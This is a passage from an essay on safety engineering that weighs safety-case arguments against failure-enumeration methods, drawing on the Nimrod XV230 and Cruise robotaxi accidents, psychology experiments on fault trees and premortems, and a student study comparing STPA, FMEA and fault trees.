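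The defeaters came from GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and a current model would probably do better. Testing this properly requires more than comparing the model's output with an existing list. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) found that some studies check whether a model can reproduce what people have already written. Such a test gives a model no credit for finding a real danger that those people missed.

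### Defeater Cards

Engineers who find more doubts also have more to track. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often fail to record why they raised or dismissed one. Without that record, an auditor can't check the reasoning, and engineers who take over the system later may not notice when a change makes an old doubt relevant again. Some published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work," which is too vague to use.

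In June 2026 Gohar and colleagues proposed a standard form, the Defeater Card, based on 16 criteria from their review. Each card records what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers have responded. One example card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. Its safety case relied on the assumption that the sensors would back one another up. According to the card's "why" section, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors. The "how" section describes a remedy, but it isn't available on all drones and some risk remains.

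So far Gohar and colleagues have shown that they can fill in the cards for very different systems, including a molecular device. They haven't tested whether using the cards helps other people find more problems, and they accept that a company could still fill in cards for minor doubts and leave out the serious ones.

### Hazards that no claim mentions

A defeater has to target some part of the safety case. None of the five lines in the hospital's narrative is about how quickly patients receive their medicine, so a reviewer who works through them may never think of the false flag that delays an urgent antibiotic. The reviewer could raise that doubt against the top claim, that the checker is acceptably safe, but that claim is too broad to suggest any particular danger.

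The CERN argument has a deliberate gap of this sort. The protection system guards against two main dangers, beam losses and magnet quenches, in which a magnet suddenly stops being superconducting. The engineers limited their top claim to beam losses. Doubts about quenches were therefore outside the argument, and the 94% doesn't reflect whether anyone would have found them. A language model given parts of a written argument to check for flaws has the same problem, because it also starts from the author's claims. Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon's warning that generic searches for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

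Assurance 2.0 offers a partial remedy. When an author divides a claim into cases, a reviewer can attach a doubt, called a defeater, that some cases are missing. The safety case then stays open until somebody answers the doubt, but this doesn't help anyone find the missing cases. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for defeaters, which they compare to hazard analysis, to separate work. In the meantime, an author in a hurry could answer every such doubt by saying that experts have reviewed the list.

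Eliminative argumentation therefore still depends on the completeness premise. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee that engineers will identify all relevant defeaters.

A counter-case avoids the attachment problem because its author writes new claims. Someone trying to show that the checker harms patients could start with delayed antibiotics, even if the hospital's narrative never mentions them. This is more likely if the author begins before reading the safety case, since someone who has just read its five lines will naturally attack those. But the author still has to think of the delay, and starting a counter-case from scratch is no more likely to prompt that idea than a premortem is.

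Doing a hazard analysis first helps more. The STPA of the checker started with two hazards, an unsafe dose and a late medicine. If the hospital turns each hazard into a claim, reviewers with doubts about delay will have a specific claim to challenge. Rushby requires the safety case to establish that the hazard analysis was complete and effective, so reviewers can challenge the analysis too, for example by pointing out that nobody from the wards took part. An argument can include hazards that involve people in the same way. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) uses a structured argument to evaluate an AI system that monitors a robotic arm in human spaceflight, and includes the risk that operators would trust the system too much and become complacent.

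The hospital could do all three: analyse the hazards, have reviewers attack the resulting argument, and ask an outside pharmacist to write a counter-case without seeing that argument. A hazard would then go unnoticed only if all three searches missed it. The benefit would be smaller if everyone involved lacked the same experience, such as working a night shift on the ward. How much each search would add is unknown. Viger and colleagues regard FMEA and fault trees as complements to a safety case and did not compare their method with either, but they suggest that other researchers could use the CERN argument as a benchmark for such a comparison.

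## Whether safety cases have hidden failures in practice

Critics and defenders of safety cases both cite the loss of the aircraft Nimrod XV230, which Haddon-Cave investigated. Wilkinson complains that Leveson's 2011 paper relies heavily on the accident. Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft, and concludes that safety cases are crucial if people use them well. Both sides can cite the accident because the people who wrote the safety case presumed that the Nimrod was safe but also listed its hazards, including the hot pipe that started the fire.

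### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, one Nimrod, XV230, was on its way to a mission over Afghanistan when it refuelled from a tanker. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew got a bomb bay fire warning eleven minutes later, and smoke entered the cabin. They turned towards Kandahar and made a distress call. Radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning, and soon afterwards a Harrier pilot above them reported that the aircraft had exploded.

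*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report on the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, traces the fire to three design changes. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted the cross-feed duct, a hot-air pipe that ran through a bay beside a fuel tank. In about 1979 its successor company added a cooling system that used the duct, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment.

The most likely source of the fuel was a tank that overflowed during refuelling. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that a valve could release excess fuel, as designed, and that the fuel could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep into the bay with the hot duct. The Authority, which regulates British military flying, considers it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The Nimrod accident is therefore probably one of those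 Leveson describes, in which nothing breaks. An FMEA would have listed a leaking fuel coupling, the second most likely source, but might well have omitted a valve that was working properly.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, began the safety case in 2001, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork. The Military Aviation Authority lists several claims in the safety case that did not match the aircraft:

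| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay had a system to detect and suppress fires | It had neither |
| Crews used the cross-feed duct only to start the engines | They used it throughout the flight, to supply air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the hot-air pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
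| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the last claim was about a whole aircraft, more than 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce 30 leaks a year. People who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected most of these claims, but Haddon-Cave found that nobody at its home base had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

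The hazard list included the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. According to Haddon-Cave, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The Ministry's team then graded the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". The team's leader, George Baber, later told the inquest that there had been mistakes in the hazard assessment. Army Technology reported that he called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe.

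So the accident counts against careless enumeration as well as against presuming safety. Somebody had identified the danger and written it down, but the reviewers didn't read the file. If they had, they could have seen that H73 was unfinished, which is an advantage of a list over a success narrative, where nothing marks what the author left out.

Leveson could reply that the presumption of safety caused the carelessness, and Haddon-Cave's finding about "safe anyway" supports that. But Haddon-Cave also blamed rushed work, budget cuts and the choice of a relatively junior project manager. Those problems would have weakened a fault tree or an FMEA too, so this one accident can't show how much starting with a claim of safety weakened the safety case.

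The list was also incomplete, since nobody had identified the route from the overflow valve to the bay. Staff had already seen the valve expel fuel during refuelling, and a premortem with the ground crew might have revealed this. But an adequate response to H73 might have prevented the fire even without a complete list of fuel sources, because better insulation on the duct would have reduced the danger wherever the fuel came from.

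Other safety cases have had similar faults. The Military Aviation Authority repeats a list of problems that the Health and Safety Executive found when it reviewed poor examples, including unjustified assumptions, weak treatment of software and human factors, and failure to identify major hazards, which were therefore never studied. Hawkins thinks industry has many more ineffective safety cases than good ones. Neither gives figures, so it is hard to tell how common the worst faults are.

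### A pedestrian under a driverless car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructs what the car did from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The times below are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

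- 4.8 seconds before: the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software did not take that possibility into account.
- 2.9 seconds before: the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph.
- 0.8 seconds before: she entered the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. Braking immediately would have avoided her, but the car sped up slightly.
- Impact: the car hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her.
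- 1.78 seconds after: the car stopped.
- 1.83 seconds after: the car set off again with the pedestrian underneath, and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a collision and reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. The software had registered a side impact and was no longer tracking the pedestrian, although one of the car's cameras could see her legs throughout. The car stopped early only because she was blocking a wheel, which began to slip. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure.

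Cruise's engineers had designed the car to brake for obstacles it could not identify, slow to a stop if its wheels slipped, and connect to remote staff after a crash. The company also had a written plan for responding to incidents, though its staff did not follow it that night. But both reports put safety engineering outside their scope, so they don't establish whether Cruise's engineers had considered a person trapped under the car and dismissed the possibility, or had never thought of it.

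A success narrative for the car could have included the claim "After a collision, the car pulls out of traffic and stops". Evidence that the car did this reliably would have supported the claim but would not have protected the woman underneath. In STPA, an analyst would ask when the command to pull over could be dangerous, and one answer is "when somebody is under the car". That answer is easy to give after the accident, but STPA does not guarantee that anyone would have given it before.

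The manoeuvre may have been a response to another hazard. Stalled Cruise cars had blocked traffic, and the company had faced severe public criticism. Koopman suspects this pressure contributed to the decision to let cars move without waiting for a person's approval. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian, or by keeping a safety driver on board. On the night of the crash, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

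Koopman also criticises Cruise staff who called tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" or an "insane hypothetical". He replies that developers' opinions about what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. Listing failures doesn't avoid this problem, because a team that considers a scenario absurd is as likely to leave it out of a list as out of a safety argument.

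UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles, is meant to make such omissions less likely by giving people who write safety cases long lists of pitfalls to consider. Koopman identifies himself as its primary author in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, he describes it as a list of all the "Did you think of that?" items. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly laid black road.

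Koopman's analysis of the crash does not mention UL 4600, so it provides no evidence that the standard would have led Cruise to consider a trapped pedestrian. A fair check would use the edition available before October 2023, since a later one could include scenarios added after the crash. Even if the earlier edition listed the exact scenario, it would only have prompted a team to consider it, and a team that regarded it as an insane hypothetical could have dismissed it in one sentence.

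### Leveson, Wilkinson and accident rates

Individual accidents can't show whether safety cases make an industry safer overall. In her 2011 paper, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases and similar goal-based rules had "experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson replied that she cited no source and that the published North Sea data did not support her claim. But those data begin in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they can't show whether accident rates were lower than before.

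Even with better records, the effect of safety cases would be hard to measure because major accidents are rare and have many causes, as Wilkinson acknowledges. Suppose the North Sea averaged one disaster every 20 years before safety cases, and safety cases halved that rate. The chance of 20 years without a disaster would be about 61%, compared with 37% if safety cases had made no difference. On Good's measure, 20 years without a disaster would therefore score only 0.5, compared with about 2.9 for the hospital's trial with freshly weighed patients. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson points out that their rate does not track the risk of explosions and fires.

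Leveson also compared offshore safety cases with the rules for American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson considers this a poor comparison. One organisation runs the submarines, which belong to a few classes, so it can write detailed rules that fit them all. Many companies run offshore installations, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment.

Wilkinson's best evidence is the 2003 literature review in which the consultancy Vectra credited safety cases with improving the search for hazards. Vectra reviewed *perceived* benefits and disadvantages, and found mixed views on whether safety cases had improved safety culture and communication. Some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The finding about hazards is encouraging, but companies that believe they have found more hazards may still have missed important ones.

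Wilkinson relies on a regulator that challenges safety cases to correct for confirmation bias, though he has an interest in this view as the principal architect of Australia's offshore safety authority. The remedy is sensible, but it requires reviewers who read the case and look beyond the paperwork. QinetiQ, for example, did not read the Nimrod reports. Haddon-Cave recounts a similar problem from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, led by Lord Cullen, who had earlier led the Piper Alpha inquiry. A former railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

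Reviewers also need the company to give them bad news. BAE Systems concealed the number of open hazards from its customer. According to Koopman, more than 100 people at Cruise knew that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian by the time the company met regulators and journalists, but its first report to the national road safety regulator left this out. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. The chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually closed the company (Bauranov 2026, *Crash Course for Robotaxis*).

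Wilkinson could answer that neither example is a fair test of the system he defends. He calls the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed model, and Cruise's omission was in an accident report rather than a safety case. Still, a company that wants to keep operating has the same reason to withhold bad news from a safety regulator, and a regulator with few experts of its own may not know what to ask for.

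### Research on whether safety cases work

Accident inquiries give a biased sample of safety cases. A judge may spend months examining an aircraft's safety documents after it explodes, but if an engineer finds and fixes a hazard while writing a safety case, there is usually no inquiry and perhaps no public record. Poor safety cases also attract little attention when the system happens not to fail. Researchers therefore need to study safety cases without waiting for accidents.

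One approach is to look for errors of reasoning. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease studied fallacies in real safety arguments, and Habli and colleagues include this work among methods for reviewing a safety case. In the hospital, for example, someone might argue that because nobody has reported an overdose, the checker has let none through. Fallacies are an imperfect measure of hidden failures, however. A reviewer who finds this one has a good reason to reject the argument, but has not found an overdose. And an argument without fallacies can still miss a hazard if it relies on a false premise such as "All credible hazards have been identified".

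A 2017 study for NASA by Rinehart and colleagues addressed effectiveness more directly. They identified seven claims that supporters make, including that assurance cases (a broader term that covers safety cases) are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues consider the study a valuable start but note that its evidence comes entirely from published literature, which included very little systematic testing, and from interviews in which people reported on their own practice. People who spent months on a safety case may overestimate its value, and they can't report hazards they never noticed.

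In 2020, Graydon turned such claims into hypotheses that researchers could test. Each one states that a certain form of argument gives a particular person more or better value of some kind than an alternative does. One such hypothesis would be that a success narrative reveals more hazards to a hospital's reviewers than an STPA does. Habli and colleagues find the hypotheses interesting but object that this form leaves out the type of system and the setting, so a result from an insulin pump might not apply to an oil platform.

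They also want researchers to explain how safety cases produce their effects. They recommend comparing rival explanations, including some unfavourable to safety cases, to see which best fits the observations. For the prescription checker, one explanation might be that writing "the checker receives the patient's weight" leads the author to ask when the ward measured it. A rival explanation is that the sentence reassures everyone that somebody has dealt with the weight. A researcher would learn more by sitting in on the hospital's meetings and recording which of these happened than by asking staff afterwards whether the safety case had been useful.

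Habli and colleagues expect safety cases to have some effect, if only because they cost money that a company could have spent on other safety work and may give engineers the impression that the cases are valuable. The useful comparison is with alternatives, such as detailed industry-specific rules, most of which also lack good evidence. Leveson's criticisms may be right, but the shortage of evidence about safety cases isn't evidence that her preferred methods work better.

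Hawkins has since proposed a way to reduce confirmation bias without abandoning the format. After developing each level of the argument, the safety case's author looks for reasons it might be wrong and responds to them before starting the next. An independent reviewer examines the safety case at several points during development. Hawkins demonstrates the method on the simplified insulin pump, which makes the procedure clear but can't show whether engineers with a deadline would find more hazards by following it.

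A direct test would be expensive. Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would approve two complete safety efforts for the same system so that researchers could compare them. They also cite a lack of control studies, public examples and funding, and the difficulty of sharing company data. A smaller experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could describe the prescription checker to many separate teams, randomly assign half to write a success narrative and half to list failures, and count how many teams in each group found the old weights.

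## Whether people notice what a list or a plan leaves out

Psychologists have run simpler experiments of this kind since the 1970s. In some, they show people an incomplete list of failures and ask how much is missing. In others, they ask people to imagine that a plan has failed, then count the reasons people give or measure how far their confidence falls. Many experiments used students, and most tasks were everyday ones, such as starting a car or finishing coursework.

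### Removing branches from a fault tree

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They gave 93 college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures fell under each branch. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw the same tree without three of its named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities, so a student who noticed what was missing would have counted those failures under "all other problems".

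| Who judged the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share "all other problems" should have received | Share it did receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students mostly assigned the missing failures to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26% to 43% in the first shortened tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This result is more worrying for safety, because a shorter list of failures can make the whole system seem safer. A reviewer who relies on a general impression is therefore likely to underestimate the risk, as a calculation from an incomplete tree does.

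The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but in their figures the mechanics did a little better than that. With the same branches missing, the students moved about 16% of the missing failures into "all other problems" and the mechanics moved about 41%. The difference is uncertain because there were only 29 mechanics, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the shortened one. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) describes a similar result, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

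The "should have received" figures come from people who saw the full tree, and nobody checked them against garage records, so they may overestimate some causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's original paper, *Fault Trees*, also found that people give a branch more weight when it is split in two. Naming causes one by one in the full tree might have raised people's estimates of those missing from the shortened trees in the same way. In that case the shortened trees misled people less than the table suggests, although the layout of the tree still changed their judgement of the same car.

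### Why the missing causes don't come to mind

In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same bias in professional managers. Asking the managers to think of more causes reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, then tested three possible explanations:

- Availability: people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and the words "all other problems" bring few examples to mind.
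- Ambiguity: people think of a cause but put it under the wrong branch. Someone might count a corroded cable as a battery problem, for example, because the tree has no branch for the starting system.
- Credibility: people trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

To test the third explanation, credibility, they varied the cover story to make the tree more or less believable, and found that credibility explained none of the bias. They also recorded separately which causes people thought of and how people sorted them. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse whenever the categories were unclear.

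The experiment suggests that people who review safety cases need something to bring particular causes to mind. A regulator couldn't solve the problem just by telling reviewers to be more suspicious, because people don't seem to miss hazards only through trusting the author too much.

Asking people for more causes can make them think other causes are less likely. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to think of many reasons for a fault gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to think of few. They seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of many as a sign that other problems were rare. In further experiments, this happened to people who knew little about the subject, while people who knew more relied on the causes they had thought of. A hospital that wants ten more ways for its prescription checker to fail should therefore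 ask its pharmacists, since an outsider who struggles to reach ten may conclude that the checker is safe.

### The 30% claim about premortems

A premortem, in which a team assumes its plan has failed and writes down why, is one way to prompt people to notice what their plan leaves out. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington and wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

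According to *The premortem*, an online chapter about the technique, the researchers counted the reasons people gave and found about 30% more, but didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons would list about 13. The extra three might all be versions of "the pharmacy was short of staff", which would teach the hospital little, or one of them might be the old weights.

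The comparison was between imagining an event that had certainly happened and one that only might happen, so the benefit seems to come from treating the failure as a fact. A team that asks "what might go wrong next year?" is already imagining the future, and a premortem adds the certainty that something did go wrong.

Klein also gives examples from practice, including a team preparing software for military planners. In the premortem, a member who had been silent throughout a long opening meeting said that an algorithm would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The story illustrates how a premortem can draw out what people already know, but there was no comparison team without a premortem.

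### Confidence and the risks people find

In 2010, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, according to a summary in ISCRAM's *Proceedings Book of Abstracts*, from a conference on crisis management. One group did a premortem, while others criticised the plan, listed its pros and cons, or listed only its cons. A fifth group provided a baseline. The premortem lowered confidence more than any other method. *The premortem* reports an effect about twice that of listing pros and cons or only cons.

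Lower confidence makes people's judgment more accurate only if they were too confident to begin with. After participants proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. That recovery is reasonable if the group had found the plan's real weaknesses, but the exercise could leave them falsely reassured if they had missed one.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, showed 53 students a plan for dealing with a security breach at a university. Some imagined that it had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Imagining failure lowered confidence, but imagining success didn't raise it significantly compared with the unrelated task. The second result is mild evidence against the idea that writing a success narrative makes people overconfident. However, the students may already have been assuming success,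 and groups of about 18 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

A trial described in the doctoral thesis *How to Catch a Black Swan* is more relevant to hidden failures because it assessed the risks that people found. According to *The premortem*, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six (roughly 17 to 25 teams). Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Half the methods tested were familiar ones, brainstorming and the premortem. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

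The premortem teams found significantly more "quality" risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project in which people had overlooked serious risks, so the panel could also check how well the teams found those risks, and the premortem teams did better. This is the best evidence here that a premortem helps people find what others missed. But a risk counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, so a deadly but obvious risk wouldn't have counted. The trial also compared the premortem with brainstorming, and neither has a rule for coverage, so it doesn't show how a premortem compares with a systematic method such as FMEA.

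Premortems may also change which causes people name. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a poster co-written by Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, covers four studies with 2,345 people recruited online. The participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success, but they tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely to try to improve their results when given the chance.

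In the hospital, the pharmacists might likewise blame the supplier's software and leave out that their own checks had lapsed. A team has some protection against this because a cause outside one member's work is often part of another's, so the supplier's engineer may well mention the pharmacists. The people in these studies worked alone and didn't have that protection.

### When people describe a failure and then ignore it

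Thinking of a failure doesn't help if people then disregard it. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on how people predict when they will finish a task. In the first, 78 students described how they would complete a piece of coursework. Some described the best case, some the worst case, and some just how they would do it.

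| Description | Average number of problems mentioned | Predicted finish, in days before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Realistic | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Worst case | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The descriptions in the middle row are close to success narratives. The students weren't asked to be optimistic, but on average they mentioned only one problem for every two descriptions. *Backward planning*, a study of similar predictions, also describes people's plans as idealised and likely to omit peripheral details.

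The results in the last column are less favorable to failure enumeration. Students who had just written down six problems were about as optimistic as the other students, and the small differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On average the students finished almost exactly at the deadline, and a fifth of them missed it, though none had expected to.

Newby-Clark and colleagues' fourth experiment tested whether students ignored the worst case because it was far-fetched. They asked 98 students to write scenarios about filing their tax returns, and told some to make a pessimistic scenario likely and others to make it unlikely. This made no difference to when the students expected to file. Another 98 students each read one of these scenarios and predicted when its writer would file. Unlike the writers, they took the pessimistic scenarios seriously, predicting that the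 writer would file about 6 days before the deadline if the scenario was pessimistic and about 22 days before if it was optimistic.

Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that the writers disregarded bad news because they wanted to finish early, whereas the readers had no stake in the outcome. They acknowledge that the writers also knew more about their own circumstances. Either way, the result supports having outsiders judge a list of failures. The hospital's software team could write down the problem with old weights and remain just as confident, while an outside pharmacist who read the same list might be alarmed.

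The outsiders' predictions were not accurate, though. Among the cases where the actual date was known, outsiders who read a pessimistic scenario predicted that the writers would file about 6 days before the deadline, but the writers filed 13 days before it. Those who read an optimistic scenario predicted 20 days, but the actual figure was 11. A regulator who receives only a success narrative is in much the same position as the readers of the optimistic scenario, and one who receives only a counter-case may be too pessimistic. Giving the regulator both might help, but no reader in the experiment saw both.

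Predicting a date also differs from redesigning a system. The students didn't have to fix the problems they described, and describing them didn't make anyone finish sooner. A hospital that records an old weight as a hazard can require the checker to reject old weights, which protects patients even if the software team thinks the danger is remote. A list is therefore more useful if someone has to respond to each entry than if the entries only inform a general judgement of safety.

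### Judging a chain of steps

People also make mistakes when they combine the steps of a plan, even when they can see every step. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag. One bet was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half were red, a 50% chance. Another was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of that is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A third was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were red, a chance of 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

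Most people preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one in seven, which is the reverse of their order by probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested in 1974 that this happens because people start from the chance of one step, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little.

Suppose that each of the four steps in the hospital's narrative works 95% of the time and that they fail independently. The chance that all four work is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, which leaves about a 19% chance that at least one fails. Someone who reads four claims of 95% will probably overestimate the chance that all four work. Someone who reads a list of four failures with a 5% chance each will probably underestimate the chance that at least one happens. These are the same mistake, because the two chances always add up to 100%. Multiplying the probabilities corrects it, but turning the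 narrative into a list of failures doesn't.

The bias can also exaggerate danger. When one safeguard backs up another, harm requires both to fail, and people who overestimate the chance of events happening together will overestimate the chance of both failing. Intuition tends to make a chain of successes look too likely, but careless multiplication can make it look too unlikely, as Silver's forecast for Donald Trump showed.

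### Whether "confirmation bias" is the right name

These experiments bear on Leveson's complaint that people who set out to show that a system is safe will favour evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015) similarly writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have demonstrated that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. His own experiment tested whether the notation engineers use affects the structure of the argument, but two arguments can have different structures and omit the same hazard.

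Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, does not accept the diagnosis of confirmation bias and argues that the term has a narrower meaning. In his account, it applies when a person believes something, acts as if it were true, sees the world accordingly, and ends up believing it more firmly for that reason alone. His example is a vicar who often rides fast towards a main street on a bicycle with poor brakes, just before the Sunday service. The street has little traffic, but few drivers keep to the speed limit. No car has ever been in the way, so the vicar keeps doing it.

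Ladkin agrees that Leveson is describing a bias, but thinks it is a different one that deserves its own name. A reviewer receives hundreds of pages, understands perhaps half of them, and accepts the conclusion because honest people did a great deal of work. He also warns against the opposite mistake, since a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety has many gaps.

He goes too far in saying that it is hard to call people biased if they reach the truth. Another member of the list rightly objected that getting the right answer doesn't show that an experiment was free of bias. An engineer who looks only at the trials that a checker passed has searched badly even if that checker turns out to be safe, because the next one examined this way may not be.

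His distinction between authors and readers is more useful than the argument about words, because the two problems need different remedies. An author who looks only for good news needs a method that starts from harm, while a reader who accepts an argument because of its length needs a shorter argument or more expertise. Ladkin's narrow definition also fits at least one real example. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case thought the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which is very close to the vicar's reasoning.

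None of these experiments observed engineers writing safety cases. The nearest evidence is that students with a stake in an outcome ignored problems they had just described. A company that wants to release a product has a larger stake, so Leveson's suspicion is reasonable, but it is unknown how many hazards its engineers would miss as a result.

### From car trouble to unfamiliar systems

The results may not apply to safety reviews, because the students had only a few minutes and little to lose. A safety review lasts for weeks, and its members can question one another and follow a procedure. Newby-Clark and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to groups or to formal methods, and they mention the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, whose elaborate scenario planning reportedly served it well in a difficult market.

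Professionals make similar mistakes in their own field, however. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

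The car was also an easy test in one respect. Most drivers know that a car has an ignition system, so the students only had to remember a cause that was missing from the tree. People who review a new kind of system may never have heard of the missing cause, in which case prompting can't help them remember it.

Reviewers can look for the kinds of cause that experts have overlooked before. Slovic and colleagues list several. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but people felt safe enough to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss went up. The hospital has similar problems. The checker and the pharmacist use the same out-of-date weight, and the pharmacists are less careful because the checker is there. A reviewer who had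 read about Browns Ferry and the levees could ask what the two checks have in common, and what the staff will stop doing once the checker is in use.

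## Which enumeration methods find more failures

A hazard-analysis method is supposed to help people find failures more reliably than remembering past accidents does. Engineers have tested this by applying fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA to the same system and comparing the results. Most published comparisons favour STPA, but people who developed or taught STPA ran many of them, and few measured how many failures every method missed.

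### A controlled experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 engineering students at the University of Stuttgart in fault trees, FMEA and STPA. The students worked in three groups of seven on three systems: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, and had two hours to write a list of software safety requirements, such as keeping the train's doors shut while it is moving.

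| Method | Average share of all requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

The students wrote nearly twice as many requirements with STPA as with fault trees, and the differences between all three methods were statistically significant. STPA was also the slowest method. It took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements, so its output per hour was only about 10% higher. The STPA groups may have run out of time, since they used 116 of their 120 minutes on average.

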